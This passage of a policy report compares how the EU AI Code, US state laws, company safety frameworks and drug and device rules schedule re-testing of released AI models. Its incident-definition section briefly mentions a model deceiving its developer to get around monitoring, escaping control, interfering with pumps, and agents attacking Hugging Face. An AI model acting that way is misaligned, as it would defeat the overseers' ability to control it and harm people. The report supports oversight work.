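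On 1 August, the provider has up to three reasons not to send an update. The Code requires an updated report "at least every six months", and the provider sent one in April, so the next may not be due until October. The exception for unchanged models also applies if the model hasn't changed since the April report. Finally, a more capable model is due in 19 days, and the Code doesn't require an update when one is due in less than a month.

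The near miss in June is therefore the only remaining reason to reassess the model that summer. Neither the exceptions nor the model's planned replacement removes this duty, but the Code does not specify how long a "reasonable" time is. A provider might wait for the new model in August and then argue that the old one no longer matters much. An inspector could reply that the Code allows 20 business days for most evaluations, so ten weeks should have been enough.

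If nobody had noticed the near miss, the provider would not have had to reassess the model after April. The model may already have tended to interfere with pumps when it was released, in which case its propensities had not "changed" and the exception for unchanged models would still apply. After 20 August, the old model may no longer count as one of the provider's most capable, so it might never reach a six-month date.

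The result depends on how the AI Office counts the six months. If it counted from release regardless of other updates, the April report would not postpone the August date, although the exceptions could still cancel it. Restarting the count after each full assessment is fairer to the provider, but is justified only if that assessment covered every risk. A provider that examined only the browser tool in April and reused its February results for biology should not get another six months for biology. A clear rule would keep a separate date for each risk.

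### Fast releases and "most capable" models

Judging by OpenAI's recent releases, a developer's newest model may often be replaced before its six-month update is due. GPT-5.6 Sol came 77 days after GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra came 56 days after Sol. (The gaps are 64 and 69 days if counted from Sol's limited release on 26 June.) GPT-5.5 therefore had two successors before its first update was due, at about 183 days.

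Whether GPT-5.5 would still need that update depends on what "amongst their respective most capable models" means. The plural "models" implies a group, but the Code does not define the group's size. The table shows the effect of three interpretations, assuming that each release is more capable than the one before and that no exception applies.

| Models in the "most capable" group | When GPT-5.5 leaves the group | Six-month update for GPT-5.5 |
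|---|---|---|
| The newest | Day 77 | Never due; it leaves 106 days early |
| The two newest | Day 133 | Never due; it leaves 50 days early |
| The three newest | Still in the group on day 183, unless another release follows Astra | Due on day 183 |

Under the narrowest interpretation, OpenAI would not have owed a six-month update for either GPT-5.5 or Sol. This matters less for the company's newest model, because every release requires a full assessment and the releases were less than three months apart. The six-month deadline would matter again if releases slowed. Astra began rolling out on 3 September 2026, so its update would be due on 3 March 2027 if no stronger model replaced it.

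Older models are a bigger problem. A business that has built a product on GPT-5.5 may keep using it long after Astra's release, and outsiders will continue to improve the tools around it. The problem is worst when a provider offers its strongest model only to vetted organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A schedule that covered only the strongest model would then omit the model with the most users, including most of those who might misuse it.

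Models are also hard to rank by capability. A benchmark can exaggerate the gap between two models if its harness lowers one model's score, as ARC-AGI-3's harness did with Sol. A model can be the provider's best at biology without being its best at hacking. The Code's provision on free access for outside evaluators after release ranks model versions by capability "with regard to the systemic risk", but the six-month rule has no such wording.

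Providers make these judgements first. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on providers' own criteria. She adds that providers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing as decisions in their own right, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For the six-month rule, a provider could publicly list the models it considers its most capable and explain why it left out any others on sale.

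Disclosure would not show whether the reasons were true. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others warn that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They urge the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Outsiders can currently check little themselves. CSET criticises the Code because providers only have to publish summaries of their Model Reports in limited circumstances, and the public may never learn whether a six-month update took place.

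A drafter could avoid much of the argument over "most capable" by covering every model that scores within a fixed margin of the provider's best model on a named set of tests. The rule could also cover any model that handles more than, say, a tenth of the provider's requests. This would keep a popular old model on the schedule until enough of its customers had switched to other models.

### How the drafters arrived at the rule

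The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which was open for comment until 15 January 2025, acknowledges a trade-off between precise duties and flexible ones. It says that measures should be specific enough for providers to know how to meet them and robust against circumvention, but that the rules should also be able to adapt quickly to new technology. One suggestion was "if-then" requirements, which would oblige a provider to add certain protections if its model was found to have a certain capability.

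The second draft had separate commitments on Model Reports, risk assessment throughout a model's life, and checking whether providers followed their frameworks. The final safety chapter puts lifecycle risk assessment and framework reviews in Commitment 1, and the Model Report and its six-month update in Commitment 7. Readers therefore have to combine Measures 1.2 and 7.6 to learn that the update requires a full assessment.

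One clause in the second draft required assessments during training and later enhancements at "pre-defined milestones at which the model could potentially become significantly more capable". It covered only enhancements by the provider or on its behalf. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage asked who would be responsible when customers fine-tuned a model through the provider's service. He thought the provider should bear much or all of the responsibility, because it knows most about the model's risks and is best placed to add safeguards. The final Code's ground on model changes mentions "further post-training" without limiting who does it. Its trigger points can also include the passing of time and wider user access, which the draft clause did not cover.

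Brundage, an AI policy researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, did not think the second draft was too burdensome for large companies. He estimated that a company already taking reasonable precautions would need at most one more programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with most of it. He was more worried that companies would waste effort rewriting for the EU what they already publish in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, and that this could give safety work a bad name among staff. The final Code lets providers refer to reports they have already sent to the AI Office.

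He also suggested that, instead of paperwork, outside assessors could join a company as "employees for a week" every few months and report to the EU on whether it was complying. These visits would have followed a fixed schedule, and an assessor on site could check whether a model was unchanged, which the AI Office cannot tell from the absence of a report.

The second draft contained numerical performance indicators as well as commitments and measures. Brundage objected to one that, for the highest risks, called for engineering hours on elicitation to reach 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project. He argued that meeting this target would force companies either to nearly double their engineering staff or to cut their other work drastically. The final safety chapter has no such indicators. Its deadlines are easier to check, but they don't measure how much effort a provider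 put into the work.

A third draft followed, and the Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025 after three rounds of consultation. Critics and drafters also disagreed about how often the Code itself should change. Brundage wanted quarterly updates and would have let companies follow a version up to one quarter old. The chairs recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases, because predictable rules are easier for providers to follow. The Commission has committed to a review at least every two years. Signatories would have to sign any updated version, so if the AI Office shortened the six-month interval or removed an exception, the new rule would apply only to companies that signed the update.

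## Dates and triggers in US law and in developers' own frameworks

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its main requirements until 2028. All three laws set dates for documents and reports to the state, and Illinois also sets them for independent audits. None requires a developer to retest a released model, so any schedule for retesting has to come from the developer's own safety framework.

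The two later laws closely follow California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York amended the RAISE Act to copy California's rules on frameworks and to add a reporting requirement for new and modified models. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

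A model can come under these laws after release, because a developer has to count later training towards the threshold. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tuned with another 2 × 10^25 would become a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Because the threshold may go out of date, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

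### Framework reviews and changed models

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The yearly review does not require any testing, and the developer has to update the framework only "as appropriate". New York has the same rule, and Illinois will from 2028.

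A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping control.

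The duty to report on "substantially modified" models is the closest any of the laws comes to requiring a re-evaluation, but the developer largely decides when it applies. The laws don't define the term, and a large developer's framework must explain how the developer determines that a model meets it. Smaller frontier developers must also report on modified models, but they don't need a framework, so they have no definition to apply. The report also covers only assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework. If the framework doesn't call for new tests after a modification, the developer may have nothing new to summarise.

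A change in who can use a model may not trigger a report either. The laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company that offers a model to 50 vetted organisations has already deployed it. If it releases the same version to the public a month later, it is not deploying a new or modified model.

New York might be able to close some of these gaps without new legislation. The RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Defining "substantially modified" would be a good early use of that authority.

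### Incidents

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three require a report to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. California's word "discovering" leaves more room for argument about when the period starts.

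These deadlines apply to a narrow set of events. An incident counts if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or if someone is injured or killed because a developer lost control of a model or an outsider stole or tampered with its parameters. The only event that counts without harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

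Most near misses would fall outside this definition. The attack on Hugging Face probably would too, unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way just described. The EU Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt.

None of the three laws requires a developer to re-evaluate a model after an incident. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to incidents, and it could promise a new test there. Each state will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, these totals may be too small to help a regulator estimate how often dangerous changes arise.

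### Summaries of risk from internal use

The shortest recurring deadline in SB 53 applies to models that a company uses internally. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The developer chooses the alternative schedule and only has to communicate it in writing.

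A quarterly summary could reveal a dangerous tendency in an internal model before a similar model reaches customers. But the duty applies to "any assessment" and sets no minimum number. A company that made no assessments in a quarter would seem to have nothing to send, although its framework must describe how it assesses and manages these risks. The public won't see the summaries, because all three states exempt them from their public records laws.

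New York accepts a different schedule only if the state office agrees to it. The Illinois General Assembly seems to have wanted the same rule, but its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is ambiguous because "agreed upon by the Agency" could apply either to the schedule or to the written updates about it. Drafters who want the regulator to have a veto should say so in a separate sentence.

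### Enforcing a company's own schedule

All three laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework to running new biology tests on every released model every six months, it can be fined for missing one. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, California's fine is up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's law both allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

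This approach lets each company choose an interval that suits its models, and legislators don't have to rewrite the law when testing methods change. But it discourages precise commitments, because a company that promises a test every six months risks a fine if it is late and could instead promise to test "as appropriate", which commits it to very little. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to state a maximum interval for re-testing released models, while letting each company decide how long that interval is.

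A company can also make promises in a document that the law does not enforce. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, says the company uses "separate compliance frameworks" to address the specific definitions in laws such as SB 53. An inspector should first ask which document is the company's framework for legal purposes, because a schedule that appears only in the voluntary policy may not be enforceable.

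Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit of developers' compliance. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor doesn't have to test any model, but can check whether the developer carried out every re-evaluation it promised. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

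California considered a similar rule. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois's audits will start two years sooner, so the shortage of qualified auditors is more likely to affect them.

Employees may know about a skipped test long before an auditor arrives. Illinois requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Staff who work on safety incidents can also report to the state attorney general. New York's law does not protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

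### Federal standards and the White House accord

In California and New York, a developer may follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own if the state has designated it as at least equivalent. Illinois would let a developer follow a designated federal standard instead of its whole act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is unlikely to qualify. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The reported terms include no interval or trigger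 for re-testing a released model, and no standard for reporting incidents. An auditor hired under the accord could still ask whether a company had kept to its own schedule.

### Effective compute

The first company frameworks set more precise rules than the state laws do. Three of them tied new evaluations to "effective compute", a measure of training that accounts for better methods as well as more computing power. In simplified form,

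effective compute = computing power used × gain in efficiency

If a company trains a new model with twice as much compute as its last one, using a method that needs half as much compute to reach the same result, the new model has four times the effective compute. The state laws count only the operations performed. A model trained with the new method using 6 × 10^25 operations could therefore match an older one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 and still fall below the laws' threshold.

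Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, called for one whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for one after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

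An example in Anthropic's current policy shows whether the date or the compute trigger in these rules would have applied first. In the example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, effective compute takes 12 × ln(m) / ln(9) months to grow by a factor of m. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81, in a year. The table applies both rates to the early rules.

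| Rule | Multiple | Months to reach it at 9× a year | Months at 81× a year | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | None |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 4 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3 months |

At the slower rate, the time limit comes before the multiple in every rule that has a time limit. The multiples mainly protected against a sudden jump, such as one from a much larger training run. After Anthropic lengthened its time limit to six months in 2024, the multiple would have come first if progress had been twice as fast.

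A compute multiple doesn't trigger re-evaluation of a released model that the company has stopped training, because the model's effective compute stays the same. Only the time limit could require new tests. A company could count better tools as extra compute, as Davidson and colleagues did, and by their estimates a single technique could have exceeded Anthropic's multiple. But someone would have to start re-evaluating the model with the new tools to measure that gain.

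### How the early rules changed

Anthropic loosened its time limit first, in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its policy replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other methods. The company said that testing every model in use every three months would have pushed its teams to favor frequent tests over more thorough ones.

The formula for the best interval supports this argument under certain conditions. In the invented example given with the formula, if testing every three months finds half of all problems, testing every six months costs less overall only if it finds more than two-thirds of them. A company that lengthens its interval to improve its tests should therefore publish evidence of how much they improved.

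Google DeepMind removed the numerical testing intervals from its framework in February 2025. In the second version, it promised to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", and to test more often if rapid progress made its safety margin inadequate. This could lead to more tests than a fixed interval would, but outsiders have no date for checking whether a test is overdue.

The third version, from September 2025, requires a further assessment when a later version of a model is materially more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave this condition a score of 10% for evaluation frequency. The duty ends when the company deploys a more capable model, so the rule can stop covering an older model that remains popular, much as the EU's six-month rule can.

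The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, replaced the compute multiple with a list of events. These include the release of a new frontier model, an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. OpenAI presented automated tests as a way to keep up with more frequent updates.

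There is a good case for dropping a multiple based on training, because AISI's results show that a model can achieve much more when it gets more computing power to work on a task, and a training multiple misses that gain. OpenAI's list also suits released models better than its old rule did, because it covers changes in access and features. But nothing on the list would trigger a test if outsiders built a better harness for an unchanged model.

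Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) similarly commits the company to re-evaluating released models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their capabilities. Microsoft kept a regular interval in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which calls for a first-stage assessment of the models it covers at least every six months, to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Of these five companies' frameworks, Microsoft's comes closest to a fixed schedule of tests for models that have not changed.

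### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models at the time of publication, including how the models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm, and the company's protective measures fit together. It must also address whether the benefits of training and deploying the models justify the risks.

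The reports cover public models, including older ones that have not changed. In this respect the commitment is broader than the EU's six-month update, which exempts unchanged models. It is weaker as a rule on testing, because a report can rely partly on earlier results. For each model still on sale, a useful Risk Report would give the date of every important test, the version tested and the token limit, so readers could see which results were old.

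Anthropic says it rewrote its policy mainly because of a "collective action problem". Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused to add protections and others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

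In the post *responsible scaling policy v3*, one of the policy's lead developers adds that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. The developer had pushed for the change for about a year and welcomed the Risk Reports and the move towards external review.

The collective action argument is much stronger for pauses than for tests. A company that stops training while its rivals continue may lose customers and influence, whereas one that re-tests a model already on sale loses mainly the cost of the test and can keep releasing new models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they may all lower their standards together. This is a reason to keep commitments to routine re-testing independent of what rivals do.

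Anthropic also avoids detailed thresholds in the new policy. It writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has become dangerous, and instead asks developers to make "a strong argument" for safety. Neither this standard nor the EU Code's "reasonable grounds" standard gives an inspector a score to check.

One threshold is numerical. Anthropic would consider AI research to have sped up dramatically if AI capabilities in general improved at twice the expected rate, and at twice the fastest rate it had seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the increase. For this threshold, the company plans to have at least one independent expert review its Risk Reports. The threshold depends on the pace of the whole field, so it could be met without any change in the models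 already on sale.

According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, also lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The Trust helps choose the company's board and has no financial stake in the company. An external review could reveal that a report relied on outdated tests, but the policy leaves the timing to the Trust.

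By July 2026, Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its framework, the fifth version in less than five months. Anyone checking whether the company kept a promise needs to know which version was in force at the time, and a published log of changes makes that possible.

### What the scores show

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

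Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54% overall, with 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Copying competitors would therefore improve a company's testing rules less than its governance.

The study found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. These findings matter more now that state laws can penalise a company for breaking its own framework.

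The researchers scored whether companies' documents contained a commitment, and they caution that a company's practice may differ from its documents. Google DeepMind's score of 10% for frequency is therefore not evidence that it rarely tests its models. The scoring also required judgement, and some of the standards come from industries that have had decades to develop them.

Anthropic's February rewrite set a maximum of six months between Risk Reports, a clear commitment that outsiders can verify, and the company published its reasons for the change. But it also replaced specific testing requirements with a more general duty to argue that risks are acceptable. Under the study's approach, the six-month limit would probably raise Anthropic's score, and the loss of specific testing requirements would probably lower it.

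### Who must do what, and when

The table lists what the laws and frameworks require. The state rows cover large developers, and the company rows refer to the versions dated in the first column.

| Who | On a fixed date | On an event | Must an unchanged released model be tested again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under California's SB 53 | Framework review every year; summary of internal risk assessments every three months or on a schedule the developer chooses | Report on a new or substantially modified model by its release; incident report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No |
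| Developers under New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Framework review every year; internal summary every three months or on a schedule the state agrees to; ownership and contact details renewed every two years | Report on a new or substantially modified model by its release; incident report within 72 or 24 hours | No |
| Developers under Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Ownership and contact details renewed every year; internal summary every three months or on another reasonable schedule; from 2028, yearly framework review and independent audit | Report on a new or substantially modified model by its release; incident report within 72 or 24 hours | No |
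| Signatories of the White House accord, September 2026 | None reported | None reported | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026, with later amendments | Risk Report every three to six months | External review if AI research speeds up dramatically or the Trust requests it | Not explicitly; the model stays within the Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Evaluation of new frontier models, unexpectedly large gains and significant changes in how people can use a model | Only if the conditions of use change significantly |
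| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None | Assessment of later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | First-stage assessment at least every six months | Deeper assessment if a model shows frontier capabilities | Yes, at the first stage |
| Amazon, February 2025 | None | Re-evaluation before a major update that could meaningfully improve capabilities | No |

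## How drug, device and online-platform rules schedule safety reviews

Drug regulators have checked products after release for decades. Like AI regulators now, they have had to decide how often to review a product, what should prompt an extra review, and whether approval should expire. Medical device rules add a statistical trigger, and rules for large online platforms add a duty to assess new features before launch. Regulators have changed several of these rules after trying them.

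### Drug reports that become less frequent

A company that sells a medicine in the EU normally has to send regulators a periodic safety update report. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires the report to summarise the data on the medicine's benefits and risks, including the results of all studies, and to weigh them against each other. The report must also give the volume of sales and an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine. Regulators need that estimate to turn a count of bad reactions into a rate. An AI provider's report would similarly need both the number of incidents and the number of requests the model had handled.

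The marketing authorisation, the licence to sell the medicine, usually sets the dates. The directive sets a default schedule for medicines authorised before 21 July 2012 whose licences set no dates, and for some medicines authorised in only one country.

| Time on the market | Default interval | Average wait until the next report |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 6 months | 3 months |
| Next two years | 1 year | 6 months |
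| After that | 3 years | 18 months |

On this schedule a company sends eight reports in the first ten years, compared with 20 if the interval stayed at six months. The square-root formula for the best interval justifies a gap six times as long only if the expected harm from new dangers falls to 1/36 of its original value. That is a large fall, especially for a widely used medicine, because the harm grows with the number of patients.

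According to Arthur Cox's *Pharmacovigilance legislative framework*, EU authorities can also demand a safety report at any time, and companies must monitor EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions, and other sources. The three-yearly report therefore mostly serves to catch problems that these measures miss.

Generic medicines, which are copies of an existing drug, are mostly exempt from routine reports. This resembles the EU Code's exception for AI models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. But drug regulators can demand a report on a generic when nobody is reporting on its active substance any more, for example after the original manufacturer has left the market. An AI rule could likewise end a model's exemption when the provider stops assessing the reference model.

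Regulators can also set a common due date for safety reports on all medicines with the same active substance and assess the reports together. One company may have too few cases to notice a pattern that is clear in the combined data. The nearest AI equivalent would be a joint review of products from different companies that run on the same open-weight model.

The directive sets deadlines for the regulators too. For a joint assessment, the lead assessor has 60 days to write a report, the company and the member states have 30 days to comment, and the assessor has 15 days to revise it. An expert committee then adopts the report at its next meeting. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the process takes at least 105 days, more than half of a six-month interval. An AI regulator that took that long would often finish assessing one update only a few weeks before the provider had to start testing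 for the next.

After the assessment, the authorities must consider whether to maintain, change, suspend or revoke the medicine's licence. This requirement prevents a common problem with scheduled reporting, where a company files a report on time and nobody acts on it.

The EU's detailed rules on drug monitoring, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, describe periodic reports as including a re-evaluation of the medicine. The company mainly re-evaluates existing data and does not have to run a new clinical trial just because a report is due. The six-monthly update under the EU's AI Code can similarly rely on old test results.

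### The end of the five-year renewal

EU drug law has had a second fixed date. A new marketing authorisation lasts five years, and the company has to apply to renew it. Once renewed, it normally has no expiry date, although regulators can require one further renewal on safety grounds.

A reform of EU drug law removes the routine renewal of authorisations. They will be valid indefinitely by default, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The Council of the EU's June 2025 negotiating text would allow one renewal "exceptionally", on justified grounds related to the medicine's safety.

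The main argument for the change, made in a European Parliament amendment recorded by the legislative tracking site Parltrack, is that the five-year renewal mostly repeats work that regulators do anyway. Companies already have to submit any new data that might affect a medicine's balance of benefits and risks, and regulators can act on periodic reports, on signals in the data, or through a formal review.

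Margrete Auken, then a Danish member of the European Parliament, wanted to keep a fixed date for reviewing medicines. Her amendment, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Margrete AUKEN related to 2023/0132(COD)*, called for regulators to assess the benefits and risks of every medicine except generics five years after approval, and at any other time they thought appropriate. Such an assessment can catch slow changes that never produce a distinct signal, such as when better treatments make an old drug's side effects harder to justify.

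The Council formally adopted the reform on 28 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma* (2026). The Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕП затяга контрола върху доставките на лекарства* (2026). The two institutions still had to sign and publish the new laws, which take effect 20 days after publication, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*. The new rules are due to apply from 2028, according to the timeline in EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

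*Certified Safe* argues that an AI certificate need not expire if testing continues, and the reform supports this. But the reform is weak evidence for abandoning fixed dates, because the argument for ending the renewal relied partly on the periodic reports and on a monitoring system that already existed. AI regulators have no equivalent of EudraVigilance, so without a renewal date they would have fewer other ways to find problems.

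### Eighteen months or 10,000 patients

The United States tried scheduling a single safety review for each new drug. A 2007 law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to analyse adverse reaction reports and identify any new risks within 18 months of approval or by the time 10,000 people had used the drug, whichever came later.

The number of patients matters because rare side effects show up only in large groups. With 10,000 users, there is a 95% chance that at least one will have a side effect that occurs in about three people in 10,000. With 1,000 users, the side effect would have to be about ten times as common for the chance to be the same. Even then, someone has to recognise the side effect and report it.

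The words "whichever is later" weakened the rule, because a drug that gained 1,000 patients a year would have waited ten years to reach the 10,000 users required for a review. FDA later acknowledged that many drugs for rare diseases never reached that number. Similarly, an AI rule that required a review after "six months or a million users, whichever is later" would never cover a model that only vetted organisations could use. Replacing "later" with "earlier" would solve this, although a popular model might then reach a million users, and be due for review, on its first day.

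The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 abolished this review and required FDA to publish its best practices for monitoring drug safety instead. The act also changed "bi-weekly screening" to "screenings" in an earlier provision, as FDA (2019) explains in a staff manual. This change left the agency free to set its own intervals.

FDA's first draft of the best practices set shorter intervals for some drugs than the law had required. Staff would screen reports on newer drugs every week for three years after approval, according to *Postmarketing Safety* (2019), an article in the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet. For most drugs more than three years past approval, and for those sold without a prescription, staff would instead look at new reports of particular "events of interest", according to RAPS, a professional association for people who work in regulation.

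Pink Sheet reported that FDA later removed biosimilars, which are close copies of biological drugs, and the first drugs of a new kind from the list for more extensive monitoring. The agency finalised the document in January 2024. Eglovitch (2024) confirmed in *FDA finalizes best practices guide for postmarketing safety studies* that the document replaced the review at 18 months or 10,000 patients.

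The new system's weekly screening is still a fixed schedule, although people often describe the system as continuous. FDA staff review the reports each week and use what they find to decide whether to investigate further. AI regulators could copy this arrangement by requiring a provider to review its monitoring data every week and to re-evaluate the model when the data meet a trigger. Reading reports takes far fewer resources than running a full evaluation, so it makes sense to do it more often. Frequent review also reduces the risk that a warning goes unread.

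The change made it harder for outsiders to tell whether FDA had checked a drug. FDA had to publish the old analyses, and until 2019 it maintained a web page for them, *Postmarket Drug and Biologic Safety Evaluations* (2019), which it then planned to archive. A published analysis showed that FDA had checked a drug, even if it found no problem. Under the Cures Act, FDA instead publishes its criteria for posting safety signals, so there may be no public record that it screened a drug with no signal. An AI regulator that chose weekly screening could avoid this by publishing the date of each screening.

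### How much scheduled reviews find

It is hard to count the dangers that scheduled reviews have found. When a company includes a doctor's report of liver damage in its next periodic update, both the report and the scheduled update contribute to whatever regulators do next. A fair comparison would have to establish when someone first noticed the problem and whether anyone would have acted on it without the scheduled review.

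Spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies submit outside any study, seem to matter a great deal. Lester and colleagues (2013), a group that included FDA staff, examined the safety changes to drug labels that the agency approved in 2010. Spontaneous reports provided evidence for about half of these changes, far more than clinical trials did. The median change came 11 years after the drug's approval.

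The 11-year figure means that a single early review, such as one at 18 months, would come long before most of these label changes, although the figure is high partly because so many drugs on the market are old. It supports continued monitoring more than any particular interval. The study also counted label changes without measuring lives saved, and a small correction to a label may matter much less than the early withdrawal of a dangerous drug.

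Spontaneous reports may work less well for AI than for drugs. Doctors are trained to recognise side effects and know where to report them, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may not know that AI was involved. AI regulators may therefore have to use scheduled evaluations to find a larger share of problems.

### Medical devices

The EU requires more frequent safety reports for riskier medical devices. Class I devices, such as bandages, have the lowest risk, and class III devices, such as pacemakers, have the highest. Article 86 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to update their safety reports at least every year for class IIb and class III devices, and at least every two years for class IIa. Manufacturers of class I devices prepare a simpler report with no fixed interval.

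Unlike the default schedule for medicines, this interval does not lengthen as the product ages. A pacemaker may fail in its tenth year from wear that nobody could have detected in its second year. AI models may also become more dangerous with age as outsiders build better tools, so the device schedule is arguably the better guide.

Manufacturers can cover several devices in one report. Under MDCG's *Guidance on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR)* (2022), written by representatives of EU member states, the manufacturer chooses a "leading device" from the highest risk class in the group, and that device's schedule applies to all the others. The data must still show each device's performance separately.

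A similar rule for AI could cover a whole family of models. If a provider sold five models built on the same base, all five would share the review date of the most dangerous one. An older model would also stay on the schedule after a stronger one replaced it, which the EU Code's six-month update does not guarantee.

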